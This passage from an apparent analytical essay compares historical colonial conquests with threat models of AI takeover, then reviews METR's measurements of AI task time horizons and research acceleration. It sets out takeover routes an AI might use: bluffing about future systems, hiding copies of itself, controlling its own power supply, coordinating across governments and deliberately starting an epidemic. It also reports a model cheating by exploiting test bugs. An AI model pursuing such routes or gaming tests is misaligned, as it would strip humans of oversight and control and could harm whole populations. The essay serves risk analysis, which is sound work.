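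| Cortés would have had more than a 10 percent chance of winning without disease | 80% | Yes, and possibly more than 50 percent |
| The book would contain evidence that disease helped the Spaniards keep control later | 60% | Probably not |
| The Aztecs understood Spanish weapons and tactics less well than the Spaniards understood theirs | 80% | Yes |
| The Aztecs were at a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning | 65% | Unclear |
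| Pizarro based his strategy on Cortés's experience | 90% | Yes, and he had interviewed Cortés |

After reading several more histories, Kokotajlo withdrew his concession and said his original claims had been correct. His main reason was that Cortés had controlled Mexico through Moctezuma for months before smallpox arrived. The disease also ravaged Tlaxcala, where it killed one of the rulers who had allied with Cortés.

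He published his predictions first, which was good practice, and he reported the results that went against him. But he graded his own answers, the questions were vague, and Prescott was a poor source for settling this dispute. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck 2024) reviews eight recent books whose writers have mostly tried to get away from Prescott's picture of a few brave and resourceful Europeans overcoming an empire. The claim that Cortés ruled Mexico through a captive emperor relies heavily on the Spaniards' own accounts of what they did.

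Smallpox reached Mexico after Cortés had recruited the Tlaxcalans and entered the capital, so it can't explain his quick start. The epidemic came between his worst defeat and his final victory, so it may explain why he recovered. In Peru, smallpox arrived before Pizarro and helped to divide the empire he found. But epidemics alone don't enable small bands of outsiders to take power. Kokotajlo compared the first Aztec epidemic with the Black Death, which may have killed a similar share of Europeans, and predicted that historians would find few such takeovers after it.

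Disease probably mattered most in making the conquests hard to undo. Further epidemics over the following decades killed Cortés's former allies as well as his former enemies, leaving fewer and fewer people who might have driven the Spaniards out. The Spaniards could replace their own losses from across the ocean.

### Whose war was it?

Many historians no longer think that a few hundred Spaniards beat an empire by themselves. According to Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, native people saw the conquest as a civil war among themselves, in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. The historian Stefan Rinke, in a book that Dyck reviews, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the end of a larger war between Mesoamerican peoples. The Tlaxcalans had their own reasons to destroy the Aztecs, and they found the Spaniards useful. Restall has since criticised his own phrase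 "native allies", because it was often local leaders who recruited the Spaniards.

This agrees with Kokotajlo's point that conquest depends on recruiting followers. But if the attackers at Tenochtitlan were mainly a coalition of tens of thousands of local warriors, their victory is not very surprising. The puzzle is how the roughly 1,000 Spaniards among them ended up with most of the benefits.

Far Outliers' *Spanish Conquest Never Complete* (2012) reprints a passage in which Restall argues that the conquest of Spanish America never finished. The Araucanians of Chile resisted into the nineteenth century, by which time they were fighting the Chilean republic. Even where Spain ruled, most native people lived in their own communities for centuries, speaking their own languages and obeying their own elders. These communities lost their autonomy only very gradually. The settlers were mainly artisans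 and professionals who relied on native farmers for food, so they had good reason to leave the communities in place.

Sharman (2019), in *Empires of the Weak*, argues more broadly that Europeans had no general military superiority before the late eighteenth century. His article *Myths of military revolution* attributes their earlier expansion to their ability to find local allies and, above all, their deference to states too strong to attack. According to the Asian Review of Books' review of *Empires of the Weak*, Sharman treats the Americas as a special case because of disease, but thinks that even there, Europeans took decades or centuries after their first victories to gain real control.

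Some reviewers think the revisionists exaggerate how widely the myths they attack are believed. Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* accuses Restall of sometimes setting up straw men, since few modern readers believe the cruder myths about European superiority. That criticism is fair for the racial myths, but the story of a few hundred men conquering an empire is still common, and it is the version people usually cite when they discuss AI.

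A commenter who had read Restall and Sharman told Kokotajlo that Europeans hadn't conquered these places. The commenter argued that Cortés and Pizarro had destroyed two young and unpopular empires but never had the kind of control that Germany had over occupied Poland. Kokotajlo replied that by this standard Alexander the Great never conquered Persia.

Indirect rule could also be very effective. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk, one reader explained that the Spaniards at first didn't speak the local languages, so they ruled through local elites, who kept their positions, and took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour. Within a generation, Spain had extracted so much silver and other wealth that it caused inflation in Europe. An AI system seeking factories and electricity might likewise leave mayors, judges and parliaments in place.

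### Which date each side means

Kokotajlo counts a region as conquered once it has passed the point of no return. Restall and Sharman mostly discuss the visible loss of control, or the even later date when the newcomers' rule reached nearly everyone. The table gives rough dates for all three cases. The middle column is the most uncertain because it depends on what the losing side could have done.

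| | First usable evidence | Point of no return | Visible loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 1519, when Cortés landed | August 1521 for the Aztecs, later for the peoples who fought beside Cortés | 1521 in the capital, generations later in many communities |
| Peru | 1532, when Pizarro arrived | Between the capture of Atahualpa in 1532 and the failure of Manco's revolt in 1537 | 1533 in Cuzco, 1572 in Vilcabamba |
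| Indian Ocean | About 1500, when armed Portuguese fleets began to arrive | None for the region, since some ports later changed hands again | 1510 to 1515 in the captured ports, never across most of Asia |

On these dates, the Aztecs had a little over two years to respond and the Incas had five at most. The long period of incomplete Spanish rule afterwards gave neither much more time. This is the main reason to take seriously the view that the conquests were quick, even if the revisionists are right about everything that happened later.

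The Tlaxcalans had longer to turn against the Spaniards. In August 1521 about 1,000 Spaniards lived among native armies perhaps a hundred times as large, which could probably have destroyed them. But those armies had just beaten their worst enemy with Spanish help, and the new rulers treated Tlaxcala better than other communities. The Spaniards broke their treaties later, once their hold on the country was firmer. In Guatemala, the Kaqchikel also fought beside the Spaniards before turning against them. Dyck describes two Kaqchikel uprisings, the second from 1533 to 1535, neither of which ended Spanish rule.

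A country that used AI systems to defeat a rival could be in Tlaxcala's position. It would still be able to stop the systems for some time after its rival had lost that ability, but doing so would mean turning against a helpful ally that had not yet harmed it.

### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo thought it unlikely that hundreds of similar expeditions had failed, which would have made the three successes weak evidence. Three commanders from the same part of Europe had all won within about thirty years. The Aztec and Inca empires were also the two biggest in the Americas, so there were no comparable failures there to ignore. Before he found Albuquerque, he had also predicted that a third example existed.

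That prediction was a weak test, because he was looking for another success and would have counted any he found. When someone asked him about conquistadors who failed, he guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He said he didn't know the full answer for the rest of the world.

Some European attempts at conquest failed or did not last. Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's captains, tried to seize the northern part of the Inca empire in 1534. Dyck recounts that he lost many of his people in the snow of the Andes, then discovered that a rival Spaniard had already founded a city at Quito. The Welsers, a German banking family, governed Venezuela from 1528 but had lost it by 1556. Portugal and the Habsburgs committed men and money on a huge scale in North Africa, and Asian Review of Books describes the result as a "black hole". The Portuguese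 also lost their fortress at Mombasa to the Omanis in 1698. A book by Simon Park, discussed in The Spectator's *The great explorers of the past dismissed as mercenary opportunists*, retells the early European voyages as a story of disasters.

These failures count against Kokotajlo's argument to different degrees. Other Spaniards reached Quito before Alvarado, so his expedition is weak evidence about whether the Incas could have resisted him. The failures in North Africa are much more damaging, because Europeans put great effort into attacking organised states there and still failed. The successes are also less independent than they look, since Pizarro had studied what Cortés did. Together, the cases show that a small force can sometimes bring down a large empire quickly, but not how often such attempts would succeed.

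The attackers also chose their targets. Europeans in Asia mostly avoided direct war with the strongest states, as Sharman stresses. An AI could start with a weak or divided country too, but to take over the whole world, it would eventually have to confront the strongest ones, unless they gave in.

An AI would also have no safe home to retreat to. Even if the Aztecs had killed every Spaniard in Mexico, they would have had no way to attack Spain, which could have sent another expedition. An AI system runs on computers that people own and supply with electricity, so an open defeat could be permanent. No one in the Americas had this advantage, and people would lose it if the AI had hidden copies of itself or controlled its own power supply.

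### What would an AI have instead of experience?

If the conquistadors were so effective because of practice at earlier conquests, an AI would start without their main advantage. That practice also took a long time. Dyck cites a description of the Canary Islands as a place for "experimental conquest and colonization", and Spaniards had been in the Caribbean for more than 25 years when Cortés sailed for Mexico. His two-year campaign therefore followed several decades of preparation, which fits the mixed case better than the quick one.

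Kokotajlo accepted that no AI would have experience of taking over the world, but suggested that greater intelligence might bring the same benefits. He added that if he was wrong and the conquistadors had no special skill, then conquest must be easier than he thought and the danger greater. This second argument works only if nothing else explains their success. If disease or help from the Tlaxcalans does, an AI would need some substitute for it.

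An AI trained on human writing would know far more about its opponents than Cortés knew about Mexico. It could read thousands of accounts of wars, coups and frauds, including Cortés's conquest. It might still make beginner's mistakes, because deceiving a suspicious general takes more than reading about deception. But a developer may run many copies of a model at once, and what one copy learned from a small success could reach the others in minutes, whereas Pizarro had to consult Cortés in person.

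An AI might also copy one of their bluffs, though its version might be true. All three commanders gained from the belief that a powerful king backed them and would send more men, although the men who came in Cortés's case had orders to arrest him. Kokotajlo suggested that an AI could tell people that any later system they built would make the same demands, so they might as well come to terms with this one.

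People facing an AI takeover would have more warning than the Incas did. Eleven years after the fall of Tenochtitlan, the Incas still knew nothing about it, and Atahualpa walked into a trap much like the one that had caught Moctezuma. If an AI system seized part of one country and people recognised what had happened, governments everywhere could hear about it the same day.

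## Why other colonial conquests took decades or centuries

Most European conquests were much slower than those in Mexico and Peru. The English East India Company traded in India for about 150 years before it ruled any large territory there. The last independent Maya kingdom survived for 172 years after Cortés passed through, and Europeans lived on the African coast for more than four centuries before they conquered the interior. Japan and Ethiopia used this time to escape conquest, at least for a while. These cases are the main historical evidence for a slow takeover, although several of them ended quickly.

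### From trade to tax collection

For most of the 1600s, the East India Company's directors didn't want land in India, because garrisons cost money. Queen Elizabeth I had chartered the company at the end of 1600, giving 218 men a monopoly on English trade with the East for fifteen years. The charter also let them wage war but didn't mention holding territory, as Dalrymple notes in Open's *The First Predator*. Their first ship reached India in 1608, when the Mughal emperor ruled roughly 100 million people. In 1655 the fort at Madras had only 25 European soldiers, according to History Today's *Aurangzeb versus the East India Company*.

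The Mughals could have thrown the Company out at this stage, and in the 1680s they nearly did. The Company's new leader, Sir Josiah Child, wanted fortified ports and an end to customs duties, and in 1686 the Company sent ten ships and six companies of infantry to Bengal. Mughal forces drove them back. History Today attributes this partly to the English having slow matchlock muskets, too few pikemen to hold off cavalry while they reloaded, and no light field guns. On the west coast, a force loyal to the emperor besieged Bombay for fifteen months. Many of the Company's soldiers deserted to the besiegers, and the Company surrendered unconditionally in 1690, as Farooqui recounts in *When Mughals stopped East India Company’s Chittagong invasion, siege on Bombay*.

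The emperor, Aurangzeb, made the Company pay a huge indemnity but let it go on trading. He probably had the easiest chance anyone ever had to prevent British rule. But his decision was reasonable at the time, since the Company brought in customs revenue and had just lost a war badly.

The balance then shifted. The Mughal empire broke up after Aurangzeb died in 1707, and a Persian invader carried off Delhi's treasure in 1739. French attacks on the Company's posts in southern India in the 1740s and 1750s forced it to build a proper army, which by then had bayonets and quick-firing field guns. In 1756 the nawab, or ruler, of Bengal captured Calcutta from the Company. Robert Clive retook the city, then defeated the nawab's army of about 50,000 with about 3,000 men at Plassey in June 1757.

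The nawab could have won the battle with his own side's support, but one of his commanders, Mir Jafar, had made a deal with Clive and held his troops back. *Rethinking the Origins of British India* (Roy 2010) cites an Indian historian who called Plassey "a transaction, not a battle". UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company* credits the victory mainly to a rainstorm, because the Company's troops kept their gunpowder dry and the nawab's did not. Even if the rain decided the battle, the deal better explains how the Company gained a whole province from one small battle.

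The Company made Mir Jafar nawab of Bengal. In 1764, at Buxar, it defeated an alliance of the Mughal emperor, the ruler of neighbouring Awadh and a later nawab of Bengal. The emperor then gave the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two nearby provinces. Within a few years, 250 Company clerks and 20,000 Indian soldiers effectively ruled Bengal, and its taxes paid for the army.

### From tax collection to rule

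For the next few years, people in London could have stopped the Company more easily than people in India. War, plunder and famine cut Bengal's revenue, and by 1772 the Company had debts of £1.5 million and owed the government another £1 million in tax. Parliament could have let the Company fail, but in 1773 it authorized a government loan in exchange for recognition of the state's ultimate authority over the Company's territories. In 1784 Parliament created a Board of Control to direct the Company's policies. Dalrymple points out that nearly a quarter of the MPs who upheld the Company's legal right to Bengal's taxes owned shares in it.

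Parliament had more chances later to refuse to build an empire in India, because it extended the East India Company's charter for only twenty years at a time. According to UK Parliament's *East India Company and Raj 1785-1858*, the charters of 1793, 1813, 1833 and 1853 took away more and more of the Company's trading rights but left it in charge of governing India. Parliament used the control it had gained over the Company to supervise the empire.

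Indian rulers tried to catch up with European armies. Mysore, the Marathas (a group of allied states in western and central India) and later the Sikhs of Punjab all hired European officers and bought or made modern guns. This worked for a time. In 1779 the Marathas forced a Company army to surrender at Wadgaon, and Mysore won battles against the British.

Roy argues that the Company's rivals copied its weapons but could not raise money the way it did. They paid their commanders with rights to tax land, so each long war left the ruler with less money and less control. The Peshwa, who led the Marathas, had revenues of about £4 million in 1765 but only £1.6 million before the British took over in 1818. The Company's revenue in India rose from £3 million to £13 million over almost the same period. It held Bengal, which was very fertile, and auctioned the estates of landlords who didn't pay their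 taxes.

The Company used the money to hire soldiers. Roy puts its standing army at 153,000 in 1808, though Dalrymple gives 260,000 for 1803. Most of these soldiers were Indian, and the Company raised about 90 percent of its war finance in India. A coalition might still have beaten it in the 1780s, but the Marathas and Hyderabad helped it against Mysore instead. The Company took Delhi in 1803, defeated the Marathas for good in 1818 and annexed Punjab in 1849.

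By 1857, the East India Company's own Indian soldiers were the only people in India strong enough to end its rule. Much of the Bengal army mutinied that year and seized Delhi, but soldiers from Punjab and elsewhere fought for the British. The rebels lost, and in 1858 the Crown took over from the Company.

Crown rule came 258 years after the charter, but Indian rulers had roughly 45 years to respond. They had little reason to expect conquest before Plassey, and their last good chance to prevent it had probably passed by about 1800.

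### The last Maya kingdom

The Itza, a Maya people, lived around a lake in the forests of what is now northern Guatemala, with their capital on an island. Cortés crossed the region in 1525 and moved on. By 1546 Spain had colonies to the north and south. The Itza massacred a Spanish expedition in 1622, and the Spaniards captured the island only in 1697.

Geography and politics slowed the Spanish conquest of the Maya. The Maya had many small kingdoms, so defeating one gave the Spaniards no authority over the next. Soldiers were hard to supply in the forest, and defeated people could move deeper into it. The Spaniards never found one group, the Xocmo, despite repeated attempts. The region also offered them little gold or silver, so they had less reason to keep trying.

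The Itza may never have been able to use this time to make themselves safe. In the 1690s they still fought with bows and flint-tipped spears, while the Spaniards had muskets and cannons. Their point of no return could therefore have been as early as 1546, when they had Spanish colonies on both sides, or as late as the final assault. About 60,000 Maya lived around the lake when the capital fell, and war and disease killed an estimated 88 percent of them within ten years. A country that refused to use AI might likewise stay independent for a long time only because nobody had yet bothered to take it over.

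### Africa before and after 1880

Portuguese sailors reached West Africa in the 1440s, and Europeans soon had forts along the coast. Yet in the 1870s they controlled only about a tenth of the continent. African states were often strong enough to charge them rent and set the terms of trade. Disease was an even bigger obstacle. In the early nineteenth century, malaria and yellow fever could kill half a British garrison in West Africa in a single year.

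From the 1850s, regular doses of quinine made malaria much less deadly, and steamboats carried troops up the rivers. Faster-loading rifles followed, then the Maxim machine gun in 1884. At Omdurman in 1898, a British-led army killed about 10,000 Sudanese soldiers in a few hours and lost about 50. In 1884 and 1885, European governments also agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and in 1890 they agreed to restrict sales of modern guns across much of the continent.

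Some Africans tried to make weapons as good as the Europeans had. Samori Touré, who ruled a large state in West Africa, had his blacksmiths copy French repeating rifles and fought the French for sixteen years. But his workshops could not match French factories, and the French captured him in 1898. By 1914 Europeans controlled about nine-tenths of Africa.

Disease largely kept European armies out of Africa for the first four centuries of contact, but once they had quinine, they conquered most of the continent in about thirty years. Someone who judged the danger by those four centuries would have underestimated it. A single obstacle, such as poor robots, could likewise keep AI systems from taking over for a long time, and they could become dangerous soon after someone removed it.

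### Japan and Ethiopia

Japanese smiths had already copied European weapons once, soon after Portuguese traders brought muskets in 1543. The government later expelled the Portuguese and allowed only a few Dutch traders to stay, at Nagasaki. It learned from them how easily Britain had beaten China in the Opium War of 1839 to 1842, and China's defeat served as a warning.

In July 1853 an American commander arrived with four warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. Western powers soon imposed treaties that limited Japan's tariffs and exempted their own citizens from Japanese courts. Two powerful domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, at first resisted by force. After Western ships bombarded them in 1863 and 1864, they bought Western weapons, and in 1868 they helped overthrow the shogun, Japan's military ruler.

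The new Meiji government abolished the domains in 1871. Two years later it introduced conscription and a national land tax paid in cash. It also bought out the samurai, the hereditary warriors, by replacing their stipends with government bonds. This solved the problem that had ruined the Company's rivals in India, who could not free themselves from the commanders they had to pay. The conscript army defeated a samurai rebellion in 1877. Counting from 1853, Japan needed about 20 years to build a modern army and tax system, and 46 to escape the foreign courts, which closed in 1899.

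Japan was also lucky. The Western powers wanted trade there more than territory, and the Civil War kept the Americans busy from 1861 to 1865. It's hard to know whether Japan would have had its 20 years if Britain had tried to conquer it as it had Bengal.

Ethiopia had its own warning in 1868, when a British force of about 13,000 marched inland, defeated the emperor and then left. Italy occupied the Red Sea port of Massawa in 1885. Menelik II, who became emperor in 1889, signed a treaty with Italy that year, but only the Italian version gave Italy control of Ethiopia's foreign relations, and he later rejected the treaty. Meanwhile, he bought large numbers of rifles from French traders and from Italy itself, got help from Russia, and persuaded or forced regional rulers to accept his authority. At Adwa in March 1896, his army of about 100,000 defeated an Italian-led force of fewer than 20,000.

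Ethiopia won at Adwa 28 years after the British expedition and 11 years after the Italians took Massawa, but it had bought most of its modern weapons and could not easily make its own. The victory kept Ethiopia independent for nearly 40 more years, but in that time it did not build an industry that could keep up with Italy's. Italy invaded again in 1935 with aircraft and poison gas and occupied the country from 1936 to 1941.

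### The cases compared

The points of no return below are estimates. "Disputed" marks dates on which historians disagree, or on which the evidence allows very different answers.

| | First contact | Point of no return | Full administrative control | From contact to point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 1519 | 1521 (disputed) | Generations later (disputed) | 2 years |
| Peru | 1532 | 1532 to 1537 (disputed) | 1572 | Up to 5 years |
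| India and the Company | 1608 | About 1800 (disputed, from 1765 to 1818) | 1858, though princes still ruled large areas (disputed) | About 190 years |
| Itza Maya | 1525 | 1546 to 1697 (disputed) | Early 1700s | 21 to 172 years |
| Most of Africa | 1440s | 1885 to 1900, depending on the region (disputed) | About 1914, and later in remote areas (disputed) | About 450 years |
| Japan | 1543, and 1853 for the American fleet | None | Never a colony | Not reached |
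| Ethiopia | 1520 | None by 1896 | Never complete, despite the occupation of 1936 to 1941 | Not reached |

The last column makes the slow cases look slower than they were. For most of those years, Europeans either could not conquer the place or did not try. Once they were able and determined, conquest usually took between a few years and a few decades.

Kokotajlo has guessed that if the Aztecs had been able to watch the Spaniards for twenty years beforehand, their conquest would have been more like India's, and might never have happened. India's history partly supports this. Indian rulers knew Europeans well, hired them and copied their weapons. They held out far longer than the Aztecs did, though most of them still lost.

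### Which causes of delay apply to AI?

The Aztec and Inca empires each had a ruler and a capital that the Spaniards could seize, and orders given in the ruler's name reached a vast territory. The Maya had no such centre, so conquering them took longer. The modern world has nearly 200 governments, so nobody can take it over by capturing one capital. But many of those governments could come to rely on the same few AI models. If copies of those models shared an aim that people opposed, they could act in many capitals at once, which neither Cortés nor Clive could do. Using systems from several developers for the army, banks and power grid would make a society harder to capture, unless those systems cooperated.

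Disease helped the invaders in the Americas and held them back in Africa. AI systems resemble the Spaniards in the Americas because they can't catch diseases. But an epidemic that killed power station workers would harm an AI that depended on them. And unlike the Spaniards, who brought smallpox unintentionally, an AI would have to start the epidemic deliberately, and people might discover its preparations.

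Distance slowed the Company because a letter from London could take six months to reach Calcutta. The Company coped by recruiting soldiers and raising money in India. Distance would hardly delay an AI, though it would still need computers and electricity wherever it ran.

Whether defenders can copy the attacker's technology matters a great deal. Menelik could use Italian rifles against Italy because a rifle works for whoever holds it. People could also use AI to defend themselves against AI, but they would have to be sure that those systems were on their side. They would also have to keep up. Japan's reforms took about 20 years, which was fast enough because the weapons it was copying changed slowly. If AI improves a great deal every year, a 20-year programme would prepare people for systems that were long obsolete. But some defences don't require people to match the attacker, such as keeping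 the ability to cut off its electricity.

Rivalry between invaders helped some conquests and hindered others. Kokotajlo noted that European empires conquered others while fighting each other, and doubted that conflicts between AI systems would save people. In India, competition with France gave the Company the army it used against Bengal. In Ethiopia, competition helped the defenders, because France and Russia had reasons to arm a country that Italy wanted. Rivalry between AI developers or systems might help people in a similar way only if one of them gained from keeping people independent.

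Colonisers were also slow when they didn't think conquest was worth it. The Company's directors insisted in 1681 that war was against its interests, and Spain largely left the Itza alone for decades. These delays don't show how long a determined attacker would have needed. But determination was not enough for the Company, which tried to use force in Child's war in the 1680s and lost.

### How AI systems differ from colonisers

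One reader of Kokotajlo's work objected that Indians started at a disadvantage to the British, whereas people now have the upper hand over AI. Kokotajlo replied that the British had looked like the weaker side at first. The siege of Bombay supports his reply, since the East India Company had to beg for terms 67 years before Plassey.

AI systems also start from a position that took the Company generations to reach. Cortés needed interpreters, and the Company spent 150 years getting to know India's bankers, officials and court factions. AI systems already know the local languages and work inside companies and government offices, so much of the contact that came before colonial conquest has already happened through ordinary business. On the other hand, people can test AI systems, read their messages and retrain them, while Aurangzeb could not inspect Child's plans or change his ambitions.

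Copying could make an AI's forces grow much faster. The Company went from about 3,000 men at Plassey to 153,000 in 1808, doubling roughly every nine years, or more slowly if one counts the troops who were not at Plassey. It had to recruit, train and pay every soldier, while an AI would be limited by the supply of chips to run its copies.

People's control of chips and electricity might not be enough to stop an AI. The East India Company similarly depended on Indian soldiers, lenders and landlords, but each group had its own reasons to cooperate. Soldiers received regular pay and sometimes pensions, lenders earned interest, and landlords gained secure ownership of their land. To stop the Company, they would have had to withdraw their help together, and by the time many soldiers tried in 1857, others were willing to fight them.

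Chip makers, electricity companies and data centre owners could also profit from an AI that was gaining power over everyone. They would be easier to stop than the Company's helpers, because governments can order a data centre to shut down, and only a few factories make the most advanced chips. Cutting off new chips would work slowly, since existing ones last for years, but cutting off electricity would work at once if people still controlled the supply.

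### Would economic growth give a warning?

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo dated Europe's point of no return to 1700 or earlier, about 150 years before world output accelerated. If a slow takeoff ran at 10 to 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, as Christiano suggested, that gap would shrink to between 18 months and 15 years.

Kokotajlo also gave an argument that doesn't depend on history. New AI abilities could cause both faster growth and a loss of control, but he saw no reason to expect the two to take the same amount of time. Companies have to design products, build factories and make AI cheaper than human workers before the whole economy speeds up. But one very expensive copy of an AI might be enough to become the real power behind a political faction.

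A commenter objected that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population grew by about 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500, 0.39 percent between 1500 and 1700, and 0.76 percent between 1700 and 1820. Even 0.14 percent was fast by ancient standards, since it would multiply a population about 4,000-fold in 6,000 years. Kokotajlo answered that 1700 was the first time an observer could have been fairly sure of a new trend, and that the point of no return had come earlier. But he agreed that output in the most advanced countries was a better measure than world output, and that the Industrial Revolution supported his case less than he had thought.

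India and Africa weaken the case further. The East India Company lost its war with the Mughals in 1690, so in 1700 Britain's later rule over India was far from certain. According to History Today, Europeans would have left very little behind outside the Philippines if they had all withdrawn from Asia as late as 1750. India still fits Kokotajlo's order, in which the point of no return comes before growth accelerates, if its point of no return came around 1800. Most of Africa does not fit, because Europeans conquered it after growth had accelerated, using steamboats and machine guns from their new industries.

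Kokotajlo also suggested watching whether small AI failures come before large ones, how widely people understand the risk, how much the leading systems differ from each other, how many projects are near the front, and how quickly the world is changing. He agreed with a reader that the share prices of AI companies would be a better guide than world output, though not a great one. The Company's shares were an imperfect guide too. Their price doubled overnight after it acquired Bengal's treasury, long before world output accelerated. The bubble then burst in 1772, when most of the conquest of India was still to come.

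## How fast AI capabilities are growing

AI is changing much faster than the Western weapons that Japan spent about twenty years copying. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has found that the length of the software tasks these models can complete doubles every few months. In November 2026 it also estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was improving its systems about twice as fast as before, mostly because the systems were helping with the research. These results help show how long it might be before some system could attempt a takeover, but they don't measure how quickly AI could take over.

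### What METR measures

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. To find it, METR pays experienced programmers, machine learning engineers and security specialists to attempt a large set of tasks, and records how long they take. Each AI model then tries every task six times. METR fits a curve that shows how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer for people. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

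METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which tracks the results, corrects some common misreadings. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks would take a person, and the model usually finishes them several times faster. The model also doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks near the limit of its ability, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

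The table uses a set of 228 tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January. The reading for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50 percent time horizon | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
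| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | Too wide to be useful |

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. The figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 date from before the correction and may be somewhat too high. The correction matters little for forecasts, because if horizons double every four months, a 20 percent cut equals less than six weeks of progress.

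The wide margins of error matter more. Few of METR's tasks were too hard for the newest models, so METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. In January, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated by exploiting bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had tried in the same setup. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those runs.

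METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal took these figures second-hand from another news outlet, The Information.

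### From hours to a working year

The estimated doubling time depends on the starting year. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, estimated a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and noted that progress might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR still estimated about seven months for the whole period, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Later estimates are mostly close to four months.

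The 89-day figure is the least reliable of these. It is based on only two years of models, and METR's older tasks gave 109 days for the same period. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent. This made the trend line steeper, although the models hadn't changed.

Small differences in doubling time lead to very different dates. Starting from 16 hours in spring 2026, AI needs 3.4 doublings to reach a working month (about 167 hours) and 7 to reach a working year (about 2,000 hours).

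| Doubling time | Tasks of a working month | Tasks of a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months later | 20 months later |
| 4 months | 14 months later | 28 months later |
| 7 months | 24 months later | 49 months later |

On these figures, AI would reach a 50% success rate on year-long software projects between the end of 2027 and the middle of 2030.

Five months after the 16-hour reading, a four-month doubling time predicts a horizon of 38 hours, and a seven-month one predicts 26. The November reading of a working week, or about 40 hours, favours the faster trend. But the close match may be luck, because METR had changed its tasks by then and the 16-hour reading was a lower bound at the edge of what it could measure. If the horizon was 40 hours in September and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach a month in spring 2027 and a year in spring 2028.

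Someone planning a takeover would want better than even odds of success, and horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was about four hours at 80 percent success, a quarter of its horizon at 50 percent. If both horizons double every four months, AIs would reach 80 percent success on tasks of a given length about eight months after reaching 50 percent.

### Why the line may bend

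The recent pace may depend partly on how quickly companies have increased the computing power they use for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever scores well. They could increase it very quickly while it was a small part of their total computing power, but once it is a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the total. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January figures, therefore predicted that growth, which had risen from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold, would slow in 2026 or 2027. Tenfold growth a year means doubling every 3.6 months, the rate reported in November, so the slowdown had not shown up by then.

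Reinforcement learning also works best when a computer can check the answer. Tests can quickly show whether a program works, but nobody can quickly score a choice of research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports results on hard-to-score tasks from the November update. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

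A takeover would involve a lot of work that can't be scored automatically, such as judging whether an official is bluffing. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other skills, including driving and using a computer's ordinary programs. Horizons there also grew exponentially, but from very different starting points. If AI's horizon in political manipulation were a hundredth of its horizon in software and grew at the same rate, it would be 27 months behind if horizons doubled every four months, and nearly four years behind if they doubled every seven. METR measures cybersecurity skills directly, so the trend is a better guide to a takeover that starts with hacking than to one that depends on winning allies.

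The line could also bend upwards, if AI systems speed up the research that improves them.

### What would keep the loop going

According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that an intelligence explosion could produce in months the progress that would take many years at the current rate. Whether one happens depends on how quickly better AI adds research capacity and how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

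Suppose each generation of AI does twice as much research in a year as the one before. If each new generation takes 1.5 times as much research to build as the last, the time between generations shrinks from 12 months to 9, then to less than 7. If it takes three times as much, the time grows from 12 months to 18, then to 27. AI helps developers a great deal in both cases, but only the first leads to an explosion. Evidence that AI is speeding up research therefore doesn't show that the acceleration can sustain itself.

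The work that AI can't do also limits the speed-up. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The company's models were improving only about twice as fast. Both figures could be right, because making 55 percent of the research 12 times faster and leaving the rest unchanged would double the overall speed. Even if AI did that 55 percent instantly, research would go only 2.2 times as fast, so any large further gain would have to come from AI taking over more kinds of work. The employees may also have overestimated their gains, since they were answering informal polls.

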